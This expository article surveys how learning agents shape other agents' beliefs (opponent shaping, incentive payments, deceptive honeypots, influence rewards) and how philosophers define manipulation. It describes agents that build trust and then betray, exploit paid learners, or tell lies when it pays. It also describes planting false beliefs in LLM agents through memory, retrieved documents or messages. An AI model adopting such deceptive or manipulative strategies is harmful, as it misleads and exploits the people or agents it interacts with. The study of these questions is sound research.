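# Shaping other learners' beliefs, and how manipulation is defined in multi-agent learning

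## How one learning agent changes what another believes

Multi-agent learning is the study of artificial agents that improve their behaviour through experience while other agents do the same. Each agent's actions are part of the experience the others learn from, so an agent can choose an action more for its effect on another agent's beliefs than for its immediate reward. The agent that does this is called the shaper, and the agent whose beliefs or learning change is called the target. If the shaper acts in order to change what the target believes, has it manipulated the target?

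A teacher who picks a telling counterexample and a poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand both act to change someone's belief. Few people would call the teacher a manipulator, so intending to change a belief is not enough to make an act manipulative. Technical papers often use "manipulation" for any deliberate influence, where influence is a causal effect on another agent's beliefs or behaviour. In the narrower sense that philosophers debate, manipulation is influence that someone considers illegitimate, and accounts differ on what makes it so. A well-known model of planning among other agents includes a "non-manipulability assumption" but still allows deception, which means intentionally giving another agent a false belief that one does not hold oneself. Explaining why requires first describing what these agents are and what it means for one of them to believe something.

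### Reward, policy and other learners

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, which are numbers that score how things went. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a set of probabilities over actions given what it has observed so far. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the aim as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Policy gradient methods, a common family, do this by adjusting the numbers that determine the policy, such as the weights of a neural network. After a stretch of experience, they shift each number slightly in the direction that raises expected reward.

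The agent usually can't see everything that matters, just as a card player can't see the other hands. In principle, it can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the hidden part of the world, given everything the agent has seen and done. An agent with the right belief can discard its history and still act as well as possible.

Other learners complicate this, because the consequences of an agent's action now depend on everyone else's policy, and those policies are changing. A common shortcut is to ignore the changes. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses the term naive learner for an agent that improves its own reward while treating its opponent as a fixed part of the surroundings. An agent using fictitious play also treats its opponent's strategy as fixed, although the opponent is adapting too. It counts the opponent's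 past moves and plays the best reply to the averages, so it plays paper against an opponent who has played rock 60% of the time. An opponent who knows this can deliberately play rock for a while to make the agent play paper, then switch to scissors.

### Beliefs in storage and beliefs in behaviour

Some targets store explicit probabilities. In a game where each player is secretly an ally or an enemy, a target might give a certain player a 0.5 chance of being an ally. That player then hands over a useful tool, which allies do with probability 0.8 and enemies with probability 0.2. Bayesian updating multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the gift under that hypothesis, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for ally and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for enemy. Dividing by their total makes the two sum to one, so the new belief that the player is an ally is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. A second gift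 would raise it to about 0.94.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) models the observers in hidden-role games with this same rule, taking the likelihoods from the policy a player would follow in each role. The agents in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) also keep explicit probabilities for what another player wants, and the more sophisticated agents do the same for what that player believes.

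The rule gives a correct belief only if the likelihoods used in it are correct. If an enemy learns that gifts win trust and starts giving every time, a target that still assumes enemies give with probability 0.2 will reach the same 0.8 belief that the giver is an ally. But if all enemies now give every time, a gift is slightly more typical of enemies than of allies, and the correct belief is 0.40 / 0.90, or 0.44. The arithmetic is right, but the enemy's change in behavior has made the target's estimate of 0.2 out of date.

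Beliefs matter because they affect actions. Suppose the target must decide whether to open a gate for this player. Opening it gives the target a reward of 1 if the player helps and −3 if the player betrays, and leaving it shut gives 0. If allies help and enemies betray, a target that assigns probability *b* to the player being an ally expects *b* − 3(1 − *b*) from opening, so it should open the gate only when *b* is above 0.75. The target therefore keeps the gate shut when *b* is 0.5 but opens it after one gift raises *b* to 0.8.

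A simple policy-gradient learner at the same gate has a single adjustable number *p*, its probability of opening, and no record of who is an ally. If the player helps in a fraction *h* of encounters, the learner's expected reward is *p*(4*h* − 3), and training pushes *p* up whenever *h* exceeds 0.75. The learner comes to act as if it took the player to be trustworthy. Its "belief" is only this behaviour, which is less definite than a stored probability. From an opened gate, an observer who knows the payoffs can infer only that the learner acts as if the chance of help were above 0.75. If betrayal gave a reward of −1 instead of −3, the same behaviour would imply a belief above 0.5. Anyone who defines manipulation as causing a false belief first has to say what such a learner believes.

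Beliefs are easier to detect in learners with memory. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal "hidden state" from one step to the next, to estimate the value of actions in mazes and hill-walking tasks that the networks could only partly observe. They computed the correct belief separately (exactly in the mazes, approximately on the hills), without giving it to the networks, and measured how much information the hidden state carried about it. That information increased over training, and networks whose hidden states carried more of it earned higher reward. Information about facts that were irrelevant to the task decreased.

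Those hidden facts concerned the environment, but there is also evidence that agents represent facts about other agents. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), researchers at the University of Tartu trained agents to spread out over different spots on a plane, and a simple linear decoder could read other agents' goals from an agent's hidden layers. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) reports that recurrent agents learn to model their partners only when it matters. This fits what Lambrechts and colleagues saw, which was that a network trained on reward keeps the part of a belief that helps it earn reward. An implicit belief can therefore be measurable in some cases and missing in others where an outside observer would expect to find one.

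### Three routes to the target

A shaper can work on what the target observes, on how its learning step moves, or on what rewards it receives.

The gift in the ally game is an example of the first route. The target sees the gift, updates its belief about the giver, and acts on that belief. The way the target updates doesn't change, and its belief about the giver becomes useless once the roles are dealt again.

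Changes to the learning step last longer. Suppose the gradient learner at the gate has *p* = 0.5 and takes steps of size 0.1. A shaper that helps in 90% of encounters gives it a slope of 4 × 0.9 − 3 = 0.6, so after one step *p* is 0.56. A shaper that helps half the time gives it a slope of −1, and *p* drops to 0.40. The shaper can therefore make *p* rise or fall by choosing how often to help. It could build up trust over many rounds and then betray the target, having told it nothing and given only real help until then.

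Opponent shaping means training an agent to account for how its play affects the way other agents learn, whether they are rivals or partners. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested it on small language models playing repeated two-player games. The target updated its weights after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after five episodes, so the shaper's training could reward it for the results of the target's updates. Shapers used the same technique to steer their targets into exploitable play in some games and into better joint results in others.

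Sane and colleagues show that working on observations and working on learning steps have the same mathematical form. Let η stand for whatever state of the target governs its behaviour, and suppose it changes by a smooth rule

η(next) = U(η, θ, ξ),

where θ is the shaper's parameters and ξ is what the target has observed. A small change in θ then affects the shaper's return in two ways: directly, and through the change it causes in η. Put the target's stored belief in place of η, and U is Bayes' rule. Put its network weights there, and U is a gradient step. Whether the target holds its beliefs explicitly or only in its weights makes a large difference to the computation, since a belief over a few roles is a handful of numbers and a network has a great many weights. It makes no difference to the shaper's motive, which in both cases is to move η to wherever its own return is highest.

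Rewarding other agents is the bluntest way to influence them. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a policy and an incentive function, a second network that rewards other agents based on what they have done. The recipients add these rewards to their ordinary reward and take a learning step. The giver then plays a new round with the updated recipients, measures how much it now earns from the environment, and adjusts the rewards it gives, with a penalty for giving too much. Waiting for the recipients to learn is essential. Adding a "give reward" action to an ordinary learner worked unreliably, because giving a reward benefits the giver only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later.

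In the two-player Escape Room game, a door worth 10 points opens only if the other player gives up 1 point to pull a lever. Ordinary learners never got the door open. Agents that could learn to give each other rewards came close to the best possible joint score of 9.

The same paper also tested incentive-learners in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two incentive-learners ended up cooperating. When Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the incentive-learner defected while the learner it paid cooperated, and the collective reward settled near −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. It's hard to identify a false belief here, because the paid learner was following its reward, which included the payments. So if this is manipulation,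 it is for some reason other than deception. Yang and colleagues say that preventing agents from misusing incentives to exploit others is an open problem, and in their set-up the recipient can't refuse a payment. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports a further limitation, that most schemes of this kind fail to produce cooperation once the environment's reward values change.

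### The non-manipulability assumption

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) presents the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or interactive POMDP, which extends the single-agent theory of acting under uncertainty. An agent in an interactive POMDP is uncertain about both the physical state of the world and the other agent, which it represents by a model that can include the other's beliefs, preferences and way of sensing. The full state consists of the physical state and this model of the other agent.

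Including other agents' models in the state alongside the physical environment creates a problem, because the single-agent theory lets an action change any part of the state. Applied unaltered, that rule would let an agent have an action that sets its neighbour's belief to 0.99 or replaces its neighbour's reward function with a more convenient one. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi rule this out with the model non-manipulability assumption: "Agents' actions do not change the other agents' models directly." Formally, actions change only the physical part of the state. The mental part changes when the other agent observes something and updates on it.

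Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume non-manipulability, meaning that agents can't directly change each other's models, because an agent whose beliefs others could set at will would not be autonomous. In their words, the assumption precludes direct "mind control". They also assume that agents can't directly read each other's models. They present non-manipulability as a simplification too, and it is a considerable one, since the planner doesn't have to specify separately what each action does to each possible mind.

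Their own example shows how much one agent can still influence another's beliefs. Two agents stand before two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Each can listen for growls, which point to the correct door 85% of the time, or open a door, after which the tiger's position is random again. An agent that starts from even odds and hears one growl on the left assigns a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being there. The second agent can't directly change that estimate, but it can open a door, and the first agent will probably hear the creak. If the first agent believes the creak means a door was opened, it has to discard its estimate and return to even odds. A footnote goes further and allows agents to affect what others can sense, for example by switching off their lights, provided the factors responsible count as part of the physical world.

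The assumption doesn't require the evidence to be honest. Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar (2020) keep it in *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* and build a deceiver. Their defender runs a honeypot, a computer with no valuable data that is set up to attract intruders so that the defender can study them. As the attacker searches, the defender plants decoy files that the attacker can't tell from real ones. The attacker initially thinks decoys are unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it believes there is a 50% chance that the machine holds real data, which it would be sure to find, and a 2% chance that it would find a decoy if the machine held no real data. Finding a file then raises its confidence that real data exist to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01), or 98%, even though there are none. The defender never directly changes the attacker's model.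 Without the decoys, the attacker would eventually have learned that the machine held no valuable data.

Shinde and colleagues describe the purpose of such a defence as manipulating attackers into performing desired actions. Their paper also assumes non-manipulability, but this is not a contradiction because the word has two meanings in it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's assumption restricts the channel through which one agent influences another. It places no condition on whether the evidence is true, why the shaper supplies it or whom it benefits. It protects the target's autonomy only in that the target updates its own beliefs, which it still does when it is deceived. Alon and colleagues, by contrast, use "manipulation" to mean misdirecting others' beliefs for one's own benefit, which can happen entirely through observations.

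Steering a target's learning steps also passes the test. In an interactive POMDP, the other agent can be any computable function from its observation history to its actions, including a learning algorithm that works from that history. The shaper supplies experiences, and the target's own algorithm computes the learning steps from them.

Payments are harder to classify. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi include reward functions among the things an agent may not directly modify, and Yang and colleagues describe their incentives as altering other agents' objectives, which seems to break this rule. But if the payment is an event in the world that the target already valued, such as receiving money, then the shaper has offered a bribe and left the target's reward function unchanged. The equations are the same under both descriptions, so the classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent.

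The boundary between an agent and its environment matters in practice for agents built on language models. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists long-lived memory, retrieved documents and messages from other agents among the places where an attacker can plant false beliefs. Adding a false note to such an agent's memory file directly alters the agent's mind if the file is part of the agent, but gives the agent misleading evidence if the file is part of its environment.

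## How philosophers separate manipulation from giving evidence

Under Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's assumption, one agent cannot directly alter another's mind but can give it any evidence, true or false. Some philosophers have drawn a similar line for people between manipulation, which bypasses a person's reason, and giving evidence, which appeals to it. Others think the line belongs elsewhere but disagree about where.

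The debate usually starts from everyday cases. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Irving has given Tonya good reasons to do what he wants, but she still prefers to do something else. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages, nag her, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People commonly call all of these tactics manipulation. They are neither rational persuasion, which offers reasons that someone can weigh, nor coercion, which leaves someone only one acceptable choice. Defining manipulation is separate from deciding whether it is wrong. A definition has to say what these tactics have in common without also covering harmless influence, such as wearing a smart suit to an interview.

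### Bypassing reason

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) uses a clear case of bypassing from the philosopher Alfred Mele. A dean wants an academic called Beth to work harder, so he hires psychologists who brainwash her into being industrious and erase whatever values were holding her back. Beth's reasoning plays no part in the change. Subliminal advertising would be a similar case if it worked as well as people imagine.

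In Gorin's election case, Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very sceptical about God and Scripture, but he quotes Scripture in public so that these voters will think he is like them, and some vote for him because of it. Jones has plausibly manipulated them, yet he has not bypassed their reasoning, because his plan depends on it. The voters have to infer from the quotations that Jones shares their outlook, and then treat this as a reason to vote for him. Like an enemy in the ally game that hands over a useful tool, Jones supplies an observation that usually comes from a friend, and his audience updates on it sensibly.

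The case refutes the strict bypassing account, on which manipulation doesn't engage a person's rational capacities at all. A looser account, on which manipulators can use those capacities as long as they subvert them, could still be right. Jones's voters would probably have chosen differently if they had known more about him, and one could call that subversion. Gorin therefore looks at what "subvert" could mean.

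Manipulation might involve stirring up a state of mind that stops someone from thinking properly, as when officials frighten the public before introducing a security bill. But a manipulator can also exploit a flaw already present in someone's thinking. Gorin imagines a doctor who thinks a treatment would be futile for a very ill 90-year-old patient and wants her to turn it down without feeling hurt. Instead of telling her that 90% of patients survive the treatment, he tells her that 10% do not, and she decides it is too risky. The two statements are equivalent and both are true, so the doctor has influenced her only through his choice of wording.

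Perhaps, then, subverting someone's reason means keeping it from serving that person's own ends. The doctor does this, because his patient wants every chance of a longer life. But in another of Gorin's cases, Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the best arguments for atheism, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, which he does. Jacques reasoned well from what he believed and valued. This counts as subversion only if the purpose of reason is to lead people to what they really have reason to do, whatever they currently believe.

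Gorin answers this last proposal with two cases in which the target has good reasons throughout. In one, a speaker plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months and prepares by giving the friend sound advice and true information. The speaker then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In the other, a candidate who cares only about greenhouse gas emissions adopts popular positions on everything else, argues for them well, wins, and pursues an emissions policy that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular positions were also correct, so people who voted for her because of those positions had good reasons. If these are cases of manipulation, a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons.

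The speaker resembles the shaper that helps at the gate in order to betray the target later. One could reply to Gorin that the speaker was only preparing to manipulate, and that the advice seems sinister only because of the lie behind it. But on that view the shaper does nothing manipulative until the betrayal, when the target can no longer do anything about it.

Widening the account to cover every non-rational influence doesn't work either, because it would include influences that few people would call manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which may tell a smoker nothing new, and dressing up for a date, which is poor evidence of what someone is like from day to day.

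### Trickery, and whose norms count

Jones gives his voters a false belief about himself, and trickery accounts begin from cases like this. In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that manipulative action is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, by dwelling on something that matters little to the choice. Deception is therefore only one kind of manipulation. The standard example of manipulation is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who gives Othello both a false belief about his wife and a jealousy that the facts don't warrant.

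In Noggle's version, what counts as falling short depends on the norms that the manipulator thinks apply to the target, as Klenk explains in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. This matches deception, which depends on what the deceiver believes is true, and it means the theory can work without settling which emotions are really appropriate. It also means that a sincere fanatic who terrifies people about an imaginary danger is not manipulating them, because he thinks terror is the right response. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which the fanatic might be a manipulator.

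The answer can change again if we apply the target's own standards, as in one of Klenk's cases. Kelly wants Bart to vote for the candidate whom the evidence favours, but Bart trusts only sources that support the other one. Bart is also convinced that anyone associated with donkeys belongs in office, so Kelly appeals to that conviction and persuades him. Kelly thinks a belief should rest on good reasons that the believer can see, so Bart's new belief is faulty by Kelly's standards, although it is correct and meets Bart's own. Klenk is unsure whether Kelly has manipulated Bart.

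Trickery accounts have the most trouble with manipulators who aren't trying to make anything about the target faulty. Klenk describes a politician who cares nothing for the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it because she has found that this wins elections. He also describes a school cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that pupils will choose the healthy dishes. He considers both manipulative, although neither is trying to produce a false belief about the matter at hand or an unsuitable desire. One could reply that the politician's voters break a norm against acting on insincere influence. Klenk objects that this is close to circular, because manipulating people would then mean trying to make them break a norm against falling for manipulation.

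### Pressure and hidden influence

On the pressure account, manipulation lies between persuasion and coercion. The manipulator makes refusing worse for the target, but not so bad that the target has no real choice. Cases that involve no trickery, such as a child nagging for an ice cream, support this account. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version in a 1986 book on informed consent, which describes a patient who isn't convinced by the case for a drug but takes it to avoid upsetting the doctor.

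Manipulation doesn't always involve pressure. Iago puts no pressure on Othello when he leaves a handkerchief where it will mislead him. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure therefore claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. Even this is too broad if it covers all pressure, since a library fine puts pressure on borrowers and hardly anyone would call it manipulative. Joel Rudinow suggested in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only when manipulators aim it at a weakness they think will keep the target from resisting. Noggle has more recently tried to unite pressure and trickery by arguing that both work by inducing mistakes. On his view, trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. But it isn't clear that everyone who gives in to pressure acts against their better judgement, since a patient might sensibly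 decide that keeping the doctor happy is worth taking a pill.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, uses another of Rudinow's cases to distinguish psychological manipulation from situational manipulation, which changes the target's situation rather than their mind. A man called Smith wants a psychiatric clinic to admit him, but the admitting officer refuses. Smith climbs a water tower, the police talk him down and bring him back, and the clinic admits him on their advice. Smith gave the police a false belief, but he got the officer to admit him by changing the officer's situation. The learner that Yang and colleagues' agents rewarded for cooperating is in the officer's position, since the rewards changed which action earned it most. Some philosophers, such as Claudia Mills, prefer to keep the word "manipulation" for interference with how the target sees the choice, which would exclude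 such rewards.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that concealment is central to manipulation. They define manipulating people as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the target isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. This covertness explains why people feel "played" when they discover that someone has manipulated them, because they realise that they did not understand their own motives at the time. The definition covers both lies and influences that involve no false belief, such as the cafeteria layout.

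Nagging and guilt trips are rarely secret, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. On their view, these attempts fail to manipulate because targets who know about an influence can take it into account like any other fact. This reply is plausible for some guilt trips but not for a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the teenager has nothing to hide and may well get it. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, add that people complain about manipulative advertising while they are looking at it. If manipulation had to be hidden, that complaint would be a conceptual mistake.

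### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulators choose a method of influence because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the target. A method reveals reasons if it makes the target more likely to do what reasons support, and to do it because of those reasons. Emotional appeals can reveal reasons in this sense. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

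Klenk's account covers the counterexamples to the other accounts. The nagging teenager, the insincere politician and the cafeteria manager all use whatever gets results. Klenk calls this "negligence" and tests for it by asking whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the target. A teacher who discovers that an example is misleading drops it. The politician would keep using her arguments if they were bad but still won votes, so she is a manipulator even when they are good.

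Klenk sees a gap in this test. Suppose the only way to influence Mr Spock is to send him written proofs, which always reveal reasons to him. Nobody could then fail the test, yet someone could surely use proofs to manipulate him. Klenk therefore adds a second condition, that the chosen method must in fact reveal reasons, and counts anyone who violates either condition as a manipulator. This does not seem to help, since a proof meets the second condition too. The addition also has the awkward result that a sincere teacher whose explanation only confuses the class counts as a manipulator.

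The account also makes manipulation depend on facts that may never show in behaviour. Two salespeople might hand a customer the same accurate leaflet, one because it informs and the other because it sells. On this account, only the second manipulates the customer, who learns the same things from both. Gorin would probably accept that result, given his example of a candidate who argues well for policies she adopted only to get elected. Someone who wants to know whether the customer has been wronged may find it less satisfying.

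### Manipulating with true statements

The doctor who quotes the death rate says nothing false, and neither does a lawyer who mentions only the evidence that helps a client. Political theorists commonly treat withholding information as a way to manipulate people. Alan Ware's 1981 account, for example, includes getting people to choose differently by withholding relevant information, if they don't know or don't understand how this affects their choice.

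Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, examines a version in which the persuader is sincere. Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna is pro-choice, and she knows some true facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her position. She thinks he would be wrong to draw that conclusion from them, so she keeps quiet about them and gives him only what she considers good arguments. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions:

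1. The persuader is trying to convince the listener of a claim.
2. The persuader believes that the claim is true and rationally justified.
3. The persuader knows of something true that the listener might take as important evidence against the claim.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it will mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect this.

The last condition excludes many cases. Jurors know that lawyers argue for one side, and customers know that salespeople want to sell them something. It also excludes what economists call Bayesian persuasion, in which the receiver knows the rule the sender uses to choose evidence. Persuaders who run out of time and give only their most important points are not rational manipulators either, because they aren't omitting anything out of fear that it will mislead.

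Breakey argues that rational manipulation is usually wrong because it fails to respect the listener's autonomy. When Bob agreed to the discussion, he could reasonably expect to hear the evidence he would consider relevant, and Anna's strategy would stop working if she told him about it. She also treats him as someone who can't be trusted to weigh evidence. His new belief is fragile because he has no answer ready when he comes across the missing facts, and the decisions he bases on it are less his own. If Anna is mistaken, she has also given up the chance for Bob to correct her.

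One defence of Anna is that advertisers use jingles and attractive models, which appeal even less to reason, and most people tolerate them. Breakey replies that people expect this from advertisers and can step back to think, whereas Anna has interfered with the thinking itself. Another possible defence is that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and could look for more evidence. But Bob doesn't know that anything is missing, and the same defence would excuse lying, since people who believe a lie could usually have checked it.

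The best defence of rational manipulation is that true beliefs matter, sometimes enormously. The philosopher Stephen John has argued that climate scientists should not be fully open about how science works in practice. Many people have an idealised picture of science, so ordinary scientific practices can look like misconduct to them and make them doubt that the climate is warming. Breakey allows that consequences might justify rational manipulation in rare emergencies, but says that good results don't ordinarily entitle anyone to override another person's autonomy. Breakey is assuming that leaving something out overrides autonomy. That is reasonable when a persuader poses as an impartial guide, but weaker when, as often happens, nobody has settled what the listener may expect. Breakey's examples of such unclear cases include opinion columnists, doctors, and a friend who sells cars. Breakey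 also accepts withholding evidence from children, whose autonomy calls for less deference, provided that their teaching helps them to judge for themselves later.

### Intention, falsehood and harm

People can manipulate others with true but slanted statements, so manipulation doesn't require falsehood. On most accounts, causing a false belief isn't enough for manipulation either, because people often mislead each other by honest mistake.

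Manipulation doesn't need to cause harm. Gorin describes a doctor who uses the framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make the decision the patient already favours on reflection. Jongepier and Klenk point out that harm wouldn't distinguish manipulation from coercion anyway. Manipulation doesn't have to reduce people's autonomy either. Susser and colleagues regard the threat to autonomy as its deeper harm, but Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be fully autonomous and still be manipulated. In their view, researchers have to find out by experiment whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

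It is harder to settle whether manipulation requires intention. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two possible requirements. The general one is that manipulators can form intentions and act on them. The specific one is that they intend something in particular, such as making the target violate a norm. The specific requirement looks too strong. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan, whose extravagant presents make the relatives who neglect her feel guilty. Joan is plausibly manipulating them without consciously intending to. Small children also seem able to manipulate their parents before they can form complicated plans about other people's emotions. Both examples are consistent with the general requirement, because Joan and the children are at least trying to get something.

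Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong all things considered. Most people would want an interrogator to manipulate a prisoner into revealing where a bomb is if doing so could save a city. Some philosophers hold that manipulation always counts against an act but can be outweighed. Others hold that it sometimes doesn't count against an act at all, as with a feint in sport. Gorin takes the second view of the depressed patient's doctor. Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to put one another at ease. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some other right, not because it is manipulation.

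The philosopher Allen Wood opposes building wrongness into the definition of manipulation. If manipulation simply means wrongful influence, calling an act manipulative can't explain why it is wrong. So when Gorin, Klenk or Cohen calls an influence manipulative, they haven't said that it is illegitimate.

### What the accounts require of a learner

Some of these accounts apply easily to agents that don't consciously deliberate. The bypassing account requires a target with some process for responding to evidence. If that process is its learning rule, bypassing means changing the target's beliefs or policy without going through the rule, which is roughly what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi exclude. The subversion account requires only a target with goals and a method of pursuing them that can go wrong. The fictitious-play learner has both, and a rival can exploit its assumption that opponents don't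 change, much as the doctor exploits his patient's response to a death rate.

The trickery account needs a target whose beliefs can fall short of a standard, and whether an influence counts as manipulation depends on the standard chosen. In the ally game, for example, one target relies on an outdated estimate of how often enemies give gifts. It trusts the giver too much by an objective standard but not by its own, because it updated correctly on the estimate it had. Noggle's version uses the shaper's view of what the target ought to believe, and a shaper trained only to earn reward may have no such view. The objective standard is therefore the easiest to apply to learners, at least when the target stores a probability that one can check.

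The plain pressure account can apply to any target that can lose reward by refusing. In Noggle's version, pressure makes people act against their better judgement, so the target must also have a judgement to act against. The policy-gradient learner at the gate doesn't meet this condition, because it has only a probability of opening the gate and no separate judgement about whether it should.

Hidden influence is the hardest account to transfer to multi-agent learning, because Susser and colleagues define it by what the target is consciously aware of. A learner with no awareness would be unaware of every influence, including honest teaching. One could instead ask whether the target's model allows for the shaper acting to change the target. A naive learner's model doesn't, so any deliberate influence on it would count as hidden. Only the requirement that the shaper exploit a weakness could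 then separate manipulation from help.

Klenk's test looks more promising, since it concerns how the shaper chooses its methods and he thinks causal models could be used to apply it. An experimenter could change the game so that the signal a shaper uses most carried no information but still moved the target, and see whether the shaper kept sending it. A shaper trained only on its own reward would probably keep sending it, even if it was steering the target towards an outcome that was good for both. The test would therefore label many shapers as manipulators. Jongepier and Klenk ask whether a manipulator must at least be capable of following a norm of care towards the target. If so, a shaper without this capacity is not a manipulator, even if it does great damage.

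The same problem arises with intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps those that make users buy more or stay longer. The algorithm may end up with features that people would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen them deliberately. One can say that manipulation needs no intention, that the algorithm doesn't manipulate, or that it does so only in a loose sense. One can also blame its designers for not taking enough care. None of these answers gives a way to tell whether a trained agent has intentions, and some definitions written for AI systems are meant to provide one.

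## Definitions built on influence, intention and false belief

Researchers who build AI systems need definitions of manipulation and deception that they can compute or test. Causal influence is the easiest thing to measure, but teaching also influences people, so researchers add conditions. They may require, for example, that the shaper benefits, that it acts on purpose, that the target doesn't notice, or that the target ends up worse off or with a false belief. Each condition excludes some harmless influence but is harder to measure than influence itself.

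### Influence alone

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for affecting what other agents do. At each step, the shaper simulates other actions it could have taken and how the target would have responded to them. Its influence on the target is

KL[ p(aʲ | aᵏ, sʲ) ‖ p(aʲ | sʲ) ],

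where aᵏ is the shaper's action, aʲ is the target's action and sʲ is what the target can see. The first term gives the probabilities of the target's actions in response to what the shaper did. The second averages those probabilities over everything the shaper might have done, weighted by how likely it was to do it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. If there are several targets, the shaper's influence is the sum over all of them.

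Suppose the target faces the two doors of the tiger example. The shaper signals left or right with equal probability, and the target follows the signal with probability 0.9. Averaged over both signals, the target goes left half the time. The shaper's influence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. The prize's location doesn't appear in the formula, so the shaper earns the same influence reward whether it leads the target to the prize or to the tiger.

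Jaques and colleagues wanted the influence reward to encourage cooperation, and in their experiments it did. In two games where agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate, agents with the reward earned more in total than agents without it. In one game, an influencer learned to move only when going after an apple, so its movements revealed the presence of apples that a neighbour couldn't see.

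Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents might influence each other in non-cooperative ways. They argue that this isn't a problem if the influence works only through messages, because a listener that learns from its own reward can ignore messages that don't help it. Across 100 training conditions, the agents most influenced by messages tended to get more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. But the argument shows only that messages must help the listener on average. A listener that gains from following a mostly reliable speaker will keep following it, and the speaker can lie only when lying benefits it most. Jaques and colleagues say that their result may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, because a liar then loses influence.

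### Incentives

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation using four properties: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It discusses how to measure each property and what goes wrong if a definition relies on it, but doesn't settle on a definition.

An AI system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to find such incentives in a diagram of the agent's decision, its reward and other relevant variables, with arrows running from causes to effects. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if changing that variable alone to the value it would have had under a different decision would change the agent's expected reward, whichever optimal policy the agent was following. Everitt and colleagues prove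 that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the system has an incentive to change those opinions. It might, for instance, show posts that stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it still has a reason to choose posts the user would like.

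The diagram shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and drawing it requires knowing the causal relationships. It also can't distinguish good influence from bad. In the ally game, a path leads from the gift through the target's belief and the opened gate to the giver's reward. A tutor who earns a bonus when pupils pass an exam has the same kind of path through the pupils' beliefs. Carroll and colleagues mention a system that orders maths exercises to help students learn. It is designed to have an incentive to change students' beliefs and would be useless without that incentive.

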